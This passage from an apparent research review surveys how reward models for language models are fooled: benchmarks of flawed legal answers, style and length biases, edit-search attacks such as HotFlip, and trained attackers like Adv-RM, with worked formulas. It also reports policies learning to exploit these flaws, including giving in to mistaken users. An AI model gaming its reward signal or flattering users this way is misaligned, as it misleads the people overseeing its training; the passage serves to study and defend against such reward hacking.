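Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, looked for the flaws that reward models miss. Their benchmark, RewardHackBench, has 1,203 pairs of a good response and a flawed one, sorted into 13 patterns. Eight patterns concern law and compliance. For these, two New York attorneys wrote or revised the questions and good answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to add one flaw, and three law students reviewed the pairs. The flawed versions are on average only 1% longer, so a preference for length can't decide the result. The other five patterns come from LLMBar, an older set of pairs also included in the original RewardBench.

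Liu and colleagues tested eight open reward models on 967 of the pairs and kept the rest for developing a repair. They report the gold-preference rate, the share of pairs in which the good response scores higher. The table gives the average, lowest and highest of the eight models' rates for each pattern.

| Pattern | The flawed response | Average (%) | Range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up sources | Cites invented cases or statutes | 76.8 | 33.9–98.4 |
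| Legalese padding | Adds legal jargon without substance | 78.1 | 60.9–87.0 |
| Citation inflation | Adds citations that do not support the point | 70.5 | 46.3–95.5 |
| Missing elements | Leaves out part of a legal test | 62.0 | 45.7–78.6 |
| Burden inversion | Puts the burden of proof on the wrong party | 97.0 | 87.1–100 |
| User-aligned reasoning | Bends the reasoning towards what the user wants | 83.8 | 51.4–98.6 |
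| Safety disclaimers | Gives legal disclaimers instead of an answer | 86.6 | 64.3–98.6 |
| Hedge stripping | Removes appropriate caveats | 60.0 | 21.4–77.1 |
| Neighbour drift | Answers a similar but different prompt | 66.5 | 44.8–90.3 |
| Instruction drift | Follows an altered version of the instruction | 67.7 | 43.5–95.7 |
| Confident errors | Is fluent but factually wrong | 71.8 | 61.7–80.9 |
| Subtle errors | Has a naturally occurring flaw | 90.4 | 88.0–95.0 |
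| Crafted distractors | Is engaging but does not follow the instruction | 65.8 | 43.5–87.0 |

Reward models almost always detected when a response placed the burden of proof on the wrong party, but did far worse when a response left out one element of a legal test. A misplaced burden appears in the text, whereas a reward model can detect a missing element only if it has learned that the test requires it.

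Removing caveats caused the worst single result. The flawed responses drop words such as "likely" and "in most cases", so the conclusion sounds certain. GRM-Llama-3.2, a reward model with three billion parameters, scored the careful answer higher in only 15 of 70 pairs (21.4%). On 20 further pairs from the development data, it scored the overconfident answer higher every time. A reward model that ignored caveats would get about half of these pairs right, so this one must reward certainty or something that goes with it. Lawyers consider the caveats necessary, but ordinary annotators may well prefer a confident-sounding answer. If so, the reward model has learned their preferences correctly, and the fault is in the choice of annotators.

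The results for off-topic answers varied enormously between reward models:

| Reward model | Parameters | Neighbour drift (%) | Instruction drift (%) | Hedge stripping (%) | All pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6B | 58.2 | 43.5 | 71.4 | 67.5 |
| InternLM2 | 1.8B | 58.2 | 45.7 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 85.8 | 93.5 | 21.4 | 74.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 79.1 | 85.9 | 75.7 | 82.8 |
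| RM-Mistral | 7B | 44.8 | 51.1 | 57.1 | 71.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 | 8B | 90.3 | 95.7 | 62.9 | 84.1 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 8B | 50.8 | 57.6 | 40.0 | 71.8 |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 64.9 | 68.5 | 77.1 | 79.9 |

Two reward models with seven and eight billion parameters did no better than chance at preferring an on-topic answer to an answer written for a neighbouring prompt. Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 got 79.1% of these pairs right, although it had picked the on-topic answer out of four on 96.0% of RewardBench 2's Focus prompts. Accuracy is probably lower on the neighbour pairs because their off-topic answers are strong answers to their own prompts. The reward model then has to weigh relevance against quality, and it often favours quality.

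Larger models were not reliably better. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 had a lower average than a 3-billion-parameter Skywork model, although it scored higher on six patterns, lower on five and the same on two. Much of the gap in averages came from the off-topic pairs. Within the InternLM2 family, the larger model was better overall (79.9% against 70.0%), but slightly worse at spotting legal padding and much worse at spotting inflated citations. Size seems to help, but the starting model and the preference data can easily matter more.

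These figures are rough because each pattern has between 46 and 134 test pairs. The pairs also do not always isolate a single flaw. In the paper's sample pair, about a tenant who has withheld rent, the flawed answer cites an invented case but also omits the advice to file a timely response in court. The good answer is still better, but if a reward model preferred the flawed one, the invented case might not be the reason.

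### Polish against substance

Liu and colleagues held length and structure nearly constant in the legal pairs. An older benchmark, RM-Bench, deliberately varies the presentation. The correct response is better presented in the easy set, and the two responses are presented alike in the normal set. In the hard set, the correct response is plain and the incorrect one is more polished. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that a reward model can do well on the hard set only by weighting substance over style.

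*Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists scores for many reward models, including Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, which was among the best on the original RewardBench. It got 88.9% on the easy set, 71.9% on the normal set and 42.1% on the hard set. The difference of almost 47 points between the easy and hard sets comes from presentation. When the incorrect response was the more polished one, this reward model scored it higher more often than not.

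Newer reward models can largely overcome this bias. A newer Skywork model with eight billion parameters, trained on a collection of 40 million preference pairs, scored 97.6% on the easy set and 93.5% on the hard one. Its predecessor of the same size scored only 49.3% on the hard set, and the smallest model in the new series, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored only 54.8%. Many of the reward models in published experiments are older or smaller.

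### Rewrites that keep the meaning

Style can also mislead a reward model when neither response is more polished. For reWordBench, Wu and colleagues applied 28 kinds of change to pairs from the original RewardBench. Some are mechanical, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases and text converted to speech and back. A third group targets code, maths and safety, for example by shortening a program's variable names without changing what the program does.

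The tests covered seven reward models with a scoring head, three that write out their preference, and GPT-4o. All three types lost accuracy on the changed pairs, in many cases falling below 50%. The models' ranking also changed, and the scoring-head model that did best on the original pairs was no longer the best after 18 of the 28 changes.

In the original set of maths problems, every correct answer was in a box and every incorrect one was under a heading, so a reward model could rank the pairs correctly from the format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. The remaining 73% means that the reward model did not rely only on the format. But at least 22 points of its original accuracy did depend on it, and nobody could have known that from the original score.

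Another change put the chosen response in front of the prompt, with an instruction to ignore that response. The right answer to the question stayed the same, but the accuracy of a reward model that Wu and colleagues had trained in the standard way dropped from 85.5% to 28.2%. The reward model may have given the chosen response a lower score because it repeated the text to be ignored.

### Features that predict the label

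Most of these failures arise because preferred responses differ from rejected ones in many ways besides the one that people cared about. The preferred ones may be longer, have more headings or sound more certain. If such a feature helps to predict which response the annotator chose, training gives it weight, whether or not it influenced the annotator. Statisticians call such correlations, and the features involved, spurious. Wu and colleagues suggest that reward models are especially prone to learning spurious correlations because preference data is expensive and the training sets are usually small.

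A small calculation shows how a spurious feature can win. Suppose the chosen response is the longer one in 70% of training pairs. Suppose also that the reward model has some ability to detect factual errors, and that the response it judges more accurate is the chosen one in 65% of pairs. If the two clues err independently, the weights that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss are the logarithms of their odds:

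$$w_{\text{length}} = \log\frac{0.70}{0.30} \approx 0.85, \qquad w_{\text{accuracy}} = \log\frac{0.65}{0.35} \approx 0.62.$$

When length and apparent accuracy favor the same response, the reward model scores it 1.47 higher. When they conflict, the model scores the longer response 0.23 higher. This is the better choice on the training data, where the longer response is the chosen one in 56% of conflicting pairs. But on a benchmark where the longer response is always the inaccurate one, the model misranks every conflicting pair. A reward model can therefore do well on ordinary pairs and still fall below 50% on RM-Bench's hard set or on answers without caveats. Better error detection would fix the ranking once apparent accuracy became a more reliable clue than length.

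Length is the best-known case. Xu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which reward scores rose strongly with the length of the text, and policies wrote longer responses after training with PPO. But word count doesn't explain every case, as the length-matched legal pairs show. To find out what else was involved, Liu and colleagues took pairs in which a flawed response had scored higher and measured how the hidden states of their eight reward models shifted from the good response to the flawed one. They compared this shift with the shift from short good responses to long ones, which also captures elaboration, vocabulary and confidence. The cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.40, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Yet movement along the second direction correlated at only 0.20 with the actual difference in length. The reward models seem to respond to a general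 impression of thoroughness, which longer text tends to give but a response of the same length can give too. Liu and colleagues used these directions to edit the scoring head.

A reward model is justified in giving some weight to presentation, since people prefer clear and well-organised answers. It makes an error when presentation outweighs a fault that those people would have objected to if they had noticed it. When annotators miss a subtle mistake in a fluent answer, their labels train the reward model to overlook such mistakes too, and no amount of similar data will correct this. Anyone who can add pairs to the training data can also deliberately strengthen the model's reliance on a spurious feature.

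Irrelevant answers succeed for a different reason. Ordinary training pairs teach the reward model too little about relevance, and removing a bias towards long answers would not teach it to detect an answer to another question. The model needs pairs in which relevance determines which response is preferred, so some developers add random responses from other prompts as extra rejected responses.

### Aligning scores across paraphrases

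Wu and colleagues tried to make reward models less sensitive to wording without listing every spurious feature. They used a dataset in which people had rated single responses, and had a language model paraphrase each one. For a response $y$ with human rating $s$ and paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, their reward model minimises

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2 + \alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2.$$

The first term keeps the score close to the human rating. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, penalises any difference between the scores of the response and its paraphrase. With $\alpha = 10$, the paper's usual setting, a gap of 0.5 between the two scores adds 2.5 to the loss, as much as missing the human rating by about 1.6.

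Although the training used only paraphrases, it also improved accuracy on other changes to the text. When the chosen response was placed before the prompt, accuracy was 65.8%, up from 28.2%. On RewardBench's harder conversations, the average loss of accuracy across all the changes shrank from 16.6 points to 8.7. Only about half of that reduction came from better accuracy on the altered text, which rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. The rest came from worse accuracy on the original text, which fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. On safety prompts, the new reward model was worse on both the original and the altered text, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the lack of safety examples in the training data.

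The aligned reward model also chose better responses. Language-model judges preferred its results to those of a standard reward model in up to 59% of cases, both when each model picked the best of 64 responses and when those picks were used to fine-tune a policy. One of the two judges had also written the paraphrases, but the other, from a different developer, favoured the aligned model too. The results were similar when Wu and colleagues controlled for length.

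Paraphrases can teach a reward model to ignore wording, but they don't train it to judge relevance or detect missing content, because a faithful paraphrase answers the same question and leaves out the same things. An unfaithful paraphrase could do harm. If the paraphrasing model changed "this will usually succeed" to "this will succeed", the second term of the loss would train the reward model to score both the same, even though the caveat was the reason to prefer the first.

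## Editing a rejected response until it outscores the chosen one

A small change to a response may be enough to reverse a reward model's correct ranking of two responses. To measure how small, Tamber and colleagues took rejected responses that the reward model had ranked correctly and edited them a little at a time until they outscored the chosen ones. The method requires only a source of small edits and a way to score the results, so it can be used without a theory of what the reward model gets wrong.

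### The search step by step

The beam search starts from a single rejected response and has the same limits as the larger search on retrievers: 16 texts (the "beams"), 16 variants of each and 512 steps. Each variant adds one edit to its beam, so a full set of beams yields 256 new candidates per step. Up to eight of the 16 texts kept for the next step can be existing beams. The search stops early if a text outscores the chosen response.

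Keeping 16 texts at each step helps because edits interact. Deleting a word might barely change the score but make a later swap raise it much more, and a search that kept only the current best text would probably discard the deletion. The search also carries over texts from the previous step, so it can fall back on them if every new edit lowers the score. These older texts can fill at most half of the 16 places, so the search still keeps trying new ones.

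Suppose again that the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. If the best candidate at each step adds 0.03, the rejected response matches the chosen one's score after 50 steps. No single edit has to cause a serious error, so a test that makes one change and checks the ranking could easily miss the problem.

### Three sources of edits

The crudest edits are the random character and word changes that Tamber and colleagues also tried on retrievers. Although the changes are random, the attacker uses the reward model's scores to select which ones to keep.

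The second source is HotFlip, a method that Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, developed to fool text classifiers. It uses the gradient, which measures how the model's output responds to tiny changes in its input, to estimate which swap would help most. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. Let $e_{y_i}$ be the embedding of the token now at position $i$ of response $y$, and $e_b$ the embedding of a possible replacement $b$. When the target is a reward model, the estimated change in score is

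$$r(x, y_{i \to b}) - r(x, y) \;\approx\; (e_b - e_{y_i})^{\top}\, \nabla_{e_{y_i}} r(x,y).$$

The gradient on the right is the slope of the score in each direction at position $i$, and the difference between the embeddings is how far the swap moves in each. In two dimensions, if the gradient is (0.4, −0.1) and the swap moves the embedding by (1, −2), the estimated gain is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. HotFlip favours the position and replacement with the largest estimate.

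HotFlip is fast because it estimates the effect of every single-token swap from one forward and one backward pass. For a 300-token response and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size that Llama 3 models use, scoring each swap would take more than 38 million runs of the reward model. But the estimate assumes that the score changes linearly, and replacing a whole token is a large jump. The true gain could be much smaller than 0.6, or even negative, so the search still runs the reward model on every candidate it tries.

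The third source of replacements is a masked language model, which learns to fill in a hidden word from the text on both sides. Tamber and colleagues used ModernBERT-large to suggest replacements that fit the surrounding words. It makes these suggestions without access to the reward model's scores, and the search then keeps those that score well.

HotFlip needs the reward model's weights to compute gradients. The other two sources need only scores, so they are closer to the situation of a policy in RLHF, which also learns from the scores of finished responses and not from the reward model's gradients.

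### Almost every rejected response could win

The main test used a three-billion-parameter reward model built from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained without any defence. The edits from each source began with 300 rejected responses to the 100 test prompts.

| Source of edits | Needs the weights | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random character and word changes | No | 93.3% | 97.9 |
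| HotFlip token swaps | Yes | 95.3% | 93.8 |
| Masked-model swaps | No | 99.3% | 48.6 |

Both attacks succeed almost every time, so their success rates are a poor measure of which is stronger. Masked-model swaps succeeded on only 18 more responses than random changes, but they took half as many steps. A search that runs for 49 steps scores roughly 12,000 candidates for one response.

The averages count each failed search as 512 steps, so failures inflate them. The 20 failed random searches account for about a third of the total steps for that method. Without the failures, the averages fall to about 68 steps for random changes, 73 for HotFlip and 45 for masked-model swaps. HotFlip's small lead over random changes therefore comes from failing less often. It was no faster on the responses it flipped, though some of those were probably harder cases that the random search never solved, which would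 raise HotFlip's average.

Gradients helped far more against the smaller search models than against the reward models. HotFlip needed 16 steps on average against the undefended retriever, compared with 34 for masked-model swaps and 63 for random changes. This may be because the straight-line estimate is less accurate for a larger network. Keeping a reward model's weights secret would have given little protection against these attacks. Tamber and colleagues conclude that robustness research has focused too much on gradient-guided attacks.

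A step count also depends on both how much each edit raises the score and how large the margin was at the start. In the example above, a margin of 3.0 instead of 1.5 would double the number of steps even if every edit were just as effective. More steps mean that a ranking is harder to overturn, but not necessarily that the reward model responds less to each meaningless change.

### Why earlier word swaps seemed weak

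Reward models had looked much safer against attacks that replace words with synonyms. Bukharin and colleagues generated 50 to 100 such variants of a response and kept the one with the largest score increase. Human annotators judged only 13% to 20% of these attacks successful on three reward models with 27 billion to 340 billion parameters. Another attack, which rewrote responses in styles such as Shakespearean English or biblical prose, never succeeded in the experiment where a reward model supplied the gold score.

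Bukharin and colleagues give two reasons. The attacks were designed to fool older, weaker classifiers, and they were not designed for models that learn from pairs. The results of the edit search suggest a third reason, that choosing the best of 100 finished variants is much weaker than building on the best edits for hundreds of steps. The success criterion also explains part of the gap. Bukharin and colleagues compared each edited response with its original, so an attack that raised the score still failed if the judge rated the response no worse with the synonyms.

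Ebrahimi and colleagues had already found that preserving meaning severely limits word swaps. They required each new word to be close in meaning to the old one and the same part of speech, and they left common function words alone. Under those limits, one or two swaps could fool a film-review classifier on just 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. Tamber and colleagues set no such limits, so their near-total success shows what an attacker can do when the edited text doesn't have to keep its meaning or make sense.

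### Inserting an unrelated sentence

Adding irrelevant text without a search raised the same reward model's score in only 2.3% of trials. Tamber and colleagues inserted random sentences from Wikipedia and a collection of web passages into chosen responses. In some trials, they placed the sentence at the start, middle or end. In others, a language model blended it into the text.

The rate was 21.1% for the reranker and 31.2% for the retriever, which scored relevant passages with an added sentence. The difference probably comes from the models' training data. A web passage can contain unrelated material and still be the right search result, whereas annotators comparing two answers have good reason to reject one with a stray sentence.

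Even stranger text scores badly when nobody has optimised it. On the eight-billion-parameter model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, Zhang and colleagues' random tokens averaged −3.4, far below GPT-5's answers. Yet edit searches against the same model succeeded on 84% to 94% of rejected responses, so high-scoring bad texts do exist, but it takes selection to find them.

### Size, accuracy and resistance to edits

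Tamber and colleagues also ran the attacks on three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2. All three were trained on the same 26 million preference pairs, and as far as Tamber and colleagues knew, none had been adversarially trained. The table gives each attack's success rate, with the average number of steps in brackets, and each model's RewardBench 2 score as reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The first row is the undefended model from the main test.

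| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Random changes | HotFlip | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, 3B | 65.3 | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Skywork-V2, 1B | 64.3 | 86.0% (198) | 86.3% (230) | 95.0% (111) | 0.46% |
| Skywork-V2, 3B | 74.7 | 57.3% (347) | 68.3% (308) | 89.7% (180) | 0.56% |
| Skywork-V2, 8B | 84.1 | 84.0% (215) | 88.0% (166) | 93.7% (118) | 2.01% |

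The 3B Skywork model was the most resistant to all three kinds of edit, although the 8B model ranks ordinary responses much more accurately. HotFlip succeeded against the 8B model in fewer steps than against even the 1B model. Inserted sentences raised the 8B model's score most often, but in only one trial in 50, about four times the rate for the 1B model.

These results show that a larger or more accurate reward model isn't automatically harder to exploit. They don't show that three billion parameters is the best size or that growth makes reward models weaker, because there is only one trained model at each size, and the 8B model comes from Llama 3.1 while the two smaller ones come from Llama 3.2. There is also reason to expect that some of the variation is chance, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that different random seeds in pretraining led reward models with the same accuracy to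 disagree.

Comparing two 3B models suggests that training data can matter more than model size. The 3B Skywork model and the 3B model from the main test both started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but the main-test model learned from far less data, a mixture of HelpSteer3 and an earlier Skywork collection of 80,000 pairs. Random changes succeeded against it 93% of the time, compared with 57% for the Skywork model, a wider gap than between any two Skywork sizes. Even the 1B Skywork model, which is about as accurate as the main-test model, withstood twice as many random changes. The two recipes differ in more than the amount of data, so this isn't a clean test.

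Other studies have found that larger models are sometimes harder to fool. Howe and colleagues tested classifiers from two families of language models, including classifiers trained on human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. Their main attack, which is related to HotFlip, appended ten optimised tokens to the text. On film reviews, it fooled the smallest model in one family almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, however, a model with more than 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to fool. In the other family, larger models resisted the attack somewhat better on harmlessness but had no clear advantage on helpfulness.

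Model size had a bigger effect on two process reward models, which score each step of a maths solution. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used gradients to find tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. On a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, 100 such tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1. On problems not used in the search, they raised the average from 0.31 to 0.92. On the seven-billion-parameter version, the best result was only a rise from 0.29 to 0.35.

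A Qwen model, also with seven billion parameters, resisted the attack completely, and its score fell from 0.66 to 0.44. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to its scoring rule, which gives a solution the score of its weakest step, so tokens that improve one step don't raise the overall score if they damage another. Three reward models are too few to separate the effects of size and design, but the results show that a larger model can be much harder to attack, the reverse of what happened between the 3B and 8B Skywork models.

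### How close the edited text is to a policy's writing

In one example, Tamber and colleagues edited only the last part of a rejected response. The random changes left broken words, missing letters and scattered punctuation, but traces of the original sentences were still visible. This example took 4,295 changes, more than eight times the step limit in the main test, so it was far harder than a typical response. In a similar example for the retriever, the edited passage ended in dozens of near-copies of a single word.

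The HotFlip version is mostly English words, but its sentences are incoherent and jump between unrelated subjects. The masked-model version is much easier to read. Most of its sentences nearly make sense, though the meaning drifts and the grammar is often wrong.

The masked-model version is also the closest of the three to what a fluent policy would write, because every new word fits its neighbours. But the masked model fits each word to text that earlier swaps have already distorted, so a series of plausible swaps can add up to a paragraph that no competent chatbot would write. Tamber and colleagues don't report how probable the edited responses were under the policy, which would have measured how far they were from its usual writing.

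Edits can still reveal habits that a policy might learn. The tokens that worked on the 1.5-billion-parameter model in Tiwari and colleagues' attack were typically formatting marks and connecting words such as "therefore", which a policy can easily use more often. Tiwari and colleagues also varied the tokens slightly and found that the region of high scores around the optimised sequence was 2.2 times as large as the one around random tokens. A policy is more likely to find a broad region like this by chance than one precise string.

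Some searches produce text that reads naturally throughout. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses the gradient only to find the words that most influence the score. GPT-4o then rewrites those words without changing the meaning, and the process repeats until the reward model reverses its preference. The method rewrites both responses, so a reversal can come from a lower score for the chosen response as well as a higher one for the rejected response. The rewriting also isn't always neutral. In the paper's example, a sympathetic reply to someone who drinks when stressed becomes noticeably more flippant, so a lower score for it would be partly justified.

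The same paper tests stock phrases by adding an assurance of safety to the rejected response and a warning to the chosen one. A policy could learn to add the assurance to everything it writes. The warning makes the test harder to interpret, however, because a correct answer is arguably worse when it comes with a warning that it may be misleading.

Howe and colleagues attacked classifiers by adding a 25-token ending built from a language model's suggestions. At each position, the attack keeps the seven candidate endings that most mislead the classifier. On a random sample, the endings passed a filter designed to catch improbable text. Because the targets were classifiers, although one was trained on harmlessness comparisons, the result may not fully carry over to reward models. But it suggests that garbled text is a by-product of unrestricted editing and that an attacker can search among fairly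 natural wordings instead.

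## Training a language model to find bad responses that score highly

An edit search has to start again for every rejected response, but a language model trained to exploit a reward model can apply the same method to new prompts. The training works much like RLHF, except that the model is trained to find the reward model's mistakes. The two main attacks of this kind are Adv-RM (April 2025), which mostly produces readable text, and TOMPA (April 2026), which produces gibberish.

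### How Adv-RM rewards its attacker

The target reward model's score can't tell an attacker which high-scoring responses are bad, and asking people about every response would be too expensive. Bukharin and colleagues used a second reward model as a substitute for human judgement. With $r_1$ for the target's score and $r_2$ for the second model's, the attacker's reward is

$$r_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases} r_1(x,y)-\lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y)>T(x),\\[2pt] r_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

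The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for responses that the attacker's language model wrote to the same prompt before this training. The weight $\lambda$ was 8, 10 or 12. The constant $C$, which has a magnitude of 25, heavily penalizes the attacker when the target scores a response below the threshold. Both reward models' scores are standardized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

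The table works through four invented responses with $\lambda = 10$ and a threshold of 0.

| Response | Target's score | Second model's score | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, and both models agree | 1.0 | 1.0 | −9.0 |
| Good, but the target overrates it | 3.0 | 1.0 | −7.0 |
| Bad, and only the target misses it | 0.5 | −2.0 | 20.5 |
| Bad, and both models detect it | −3.0 | −3.0 | −28.0 |

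Only the third response earns a reward. With equal weights ($\lambda = 1$), it would earn 2.5 and the second response 2.0, so training would barely favor a real error over a harmless difference of opinion. Without the threshold, the fourth response would earn 27, more than any other, and the attacker would learn to write text that does not fool the reward model.

Bukharin and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and measured success by the strict criterion, which requires a high proxy score and a very low gold score. The full method succeeded 92.9% of the time. The rate fell to 16.4% with equal weights and to zero without the threshold.

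The third part is a filter that keeps a finished response only if the target scores it above the threshold and its weighted difference, $r_1 - \lambda r_2$, is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. If the differences for ordinary responses are normally distributed, about one in 40 would meet the second condition. Without the filter, the success rate was still 73.3%, so the attacker had learned to write bad responses that score well. The filter mainly removed its failures.

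The attacker started as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chatbot. Training took about 12 hours on 16 GPUs, as long as a normal RLHF run in the paper. At test time, the attacker wrote four responses per prompt, and Bukharin and colleagues kept the one with the largest weighted difference.

### When disagreement between reward models is a sign of error

Adv-RM works only if a gap between two reward models' scores usually means that the target is wrong. Bukharin and colleagues checked this in an artificial setting where they knew the gold reward. They had a 70-billion-parameter reward model relabel a set of preference pairs, then trained two smaller reward models on those labels. The two differed only in the random seed used to order the training data.

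On ordinary responses, the correlation between disagreement and the gold reward was −0.05, so disagreement barely predicted quality. On the attacker's responses, the correlation was −0.70. The target scored both sets similarly, so its scores do not explain the difference.

Disagreement between reward models is probably more informative when the responses vary more. Ordinary responses from one chatbot resemble each other and the training data, so small disagreements about them are mostly noise. The attacker's responses include some that one reward model scores far too highly, which produces much larger gaps between the models' scores. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful for finding attacks, but that subtracting it from the reward throughout ordinary training may just add noise.

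The −0.70 correlation may overstate how informative disagreement is. The paper uses one symbol for both the plain gap between two scores and the weighted difference. If the correlation uses the weighted difference, the second model's score counts about ten times as much as the target's. A strong correlation would then mostly mean that the second model and the gold model give low scores to the same text, which is likely when one was trained on the other's labels.

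The attack's success is surprising because the two small reward models had the same architecture and the same training pairs. For every test prompt, the attacker still found responses that one of them scored above average and the gold model scored near the bottom. Eisenstein and colleagues had shown that the random seed used in pretraining affects how a reward model scores new responses. Here, changing only the order of the preference data was enough for a second model to expose the first one's errors.

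Some disagreement between reward models is meaningless, because the Bradley-Terry loss lets all the scores for a prompt shift by a constant. Two models' scores for a response can differ by five points even if their rankings are identical. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing margins as well as scores. It trained several scoring heads in the same way on one small language model and found that the margin between the chosen and rejected responses also differed across heads, which a constant shift can't explain. In Adv-RM, a constant in the second model's scores cancels out because the threshold is specific to each prompt and the training algorithm compares responses to the same prompt.

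Real disagreement can also be unhelpful. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which Gleave and Irving used disagreement to choose which pairs people should label next. Reward models trained on those pairs were no better than ones trained on randomly chosen pairs. This result fits the near-zero correlation on ordinary responses.

The opposite failure matters more for safety, because two reward models can agree and both be wrong. Suppose both learned from data in which padded answers usually won, and both score a padded answer at 2.0. With $\lambda = 10$, the attacker's reward is −18, so training steers it away from an error that an ordinary policy could still exploit. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM misses bad responses that all its reward models score highly.

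Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* that this is why Adv-RM does less well on readable faults such as flattery. They trained their own attacker, the Hacker, which does not depend on a second reward model. A policy gave in to a mistaken user 47.6% of the time when trained on a reward model repaired with Adv-RM's responses, and 43.1% of the time when the repair used the Hacker's responses. The gap is small and the attackers differ in other ways, so the result only weakly supports the explanation.

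Reward models from different developers are less likely to share an error, but the risk remains. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models judged a policy's solutions to school maths problems, and the reward was their average confidence in a positive verdict. Three came from outside developers and the fourth was the policy itself. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the average reward kept rising. An average can rise without every judge being wrong, so this does not prove that all four shared a mistake, but a developer who watched only the average would have missed the decline.

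The Hacker's opponent, the Auditor, is a small classifier that looks for errors inside a single reward model, using the hidden state from which the scoring head computes the score. Beigi and colleagues tested it on 500 good responses and 500 exploits, all with high scores. The reward model gave the two groups nearly identical average scores, 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor's average probability that a response was genuine was 0.89 for the good responses and 0.21 for the exploits, a wider gap than GPT-4 achieved from the text alone (0.78 and 0.34). The hidden state therefore contained information about quality that the score left out. But the Auditor was trained on the Hacker's responses, so it may not recognise a very different exploit. When Beigi and colleagues trained an Auditor on one type of fault and tested it on another, it performed well if the two types were flattery and excessive length,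 but much worse if either was cheating on coding tests.

### Adv-RM against three large reward models

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that were then among the best on the original RewardBench. The models had 27 billion, 70 billion and 340 billion parameters, all much larger than the attacker. The researchers used the 70B Nemotron model as the second reward model when attacking the other two, and an in-house model when attacking the 70B model.

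The table gives the percentage of attacks that each judge counted as successful. The over-optimised policy, included for comparison, is a chatbot trained on the target's score for three times as long as the training that gave the best results.

| Target | Attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | Adv-RM | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| | Over-optimised policy | 20 | 32 | 14 |
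| | Synonyms | 20 | 56 | 2 |
| Nemotron 70B | Adv-RM | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| | Over-optimised policy | 24 | 7 | 3 |
| | Synonyms | 13 | 27 | 1 |
| Nemotron 340B | Adv-RM | 79 | 76 | 82 |
| | Over-optimised policy | 18 | 23 | 19 |
| | Synonyms | 18 | 38 | 2 |

Four annotators judged about 50 pairs per method without knowing which attack had produced them, and they could call two responses equally good. The language models judged pairs of responses to 128 prompts in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times. The standard error of the human figures is 5 to 6 percentage points for the two Nemotron models, so the difference between 83% and 79% could be due to chance. The gap between Adv-RM and the other attacks is far larger.

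The attacker found a different weakness in each model. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt. The 70B model failed to penalize nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the 340B model rewarded responses without punctuation. These faults are not equally serious, because an answer without punctuation may still be correct, while a repeated question is useless. Both count as successful attacks because the criterion only requires that a better response scored lower.

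The type of weakness may also explain why Llama 405B recognised so few of the attacks on the 70B model. Those attacks put gibberish in the middle of an otherwise fluent answer, and a language model judge could overlook it just as the reward model did. All the judges agreed almost perfectly about attacks that repeated the prompt, which are easier to spot. A team that relied on Llama 405B alone would have thought the 70B model much safer than the 340B one, although human annotators saw no clear difference.

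Attacks rarely transferred from one reward model to another. Bukharin and colleagues found weak transfer involving the Skywork attacks and none between the two Nemotron models. The lack of transfer from the 340B model to the 70B model doesn't show that they have few weaknesses in common. The attacker for the 340B model was rewarded for responses that the 70B model scored low, so training ruled out attacks that fool both. The lack of transfer from the 70B model to the 340B model is better evidence, because that attacker's training didn't discourage responses that also fool the 340B model.

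In the artificial setting, Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts by both the standard and the strict criterion. Responses taken at random from other prompts never succeeded. In the tests on closely matched prompts, reward models confused answers to similar questions, but answers to random questions were too obviously wrong to score highly with this reward model.

Adv-RM's results show that strict judging doesn't fully explain why synonym attacks did much worse than the edit searches by Tamber and colleagues. People checked the quality of the synonym attacks, whereas the edit searches kept the original labels. But Adv-RM's responses passed the same human check as the synonym attacks 79% to 100% of the time, so these models do give high scores to some responses that people recognise as bad. The synonym attacks searched at most 100 variants, which was a poor way to find such responses.

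### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Adv-RM's attacker writes text, so it starts by searching among ordinary sentences. In *Beyond Semantic Manipulation*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) introduced the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA), whose responses are nonsense from the start. They later revised the paper and its results and retitled it *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*.

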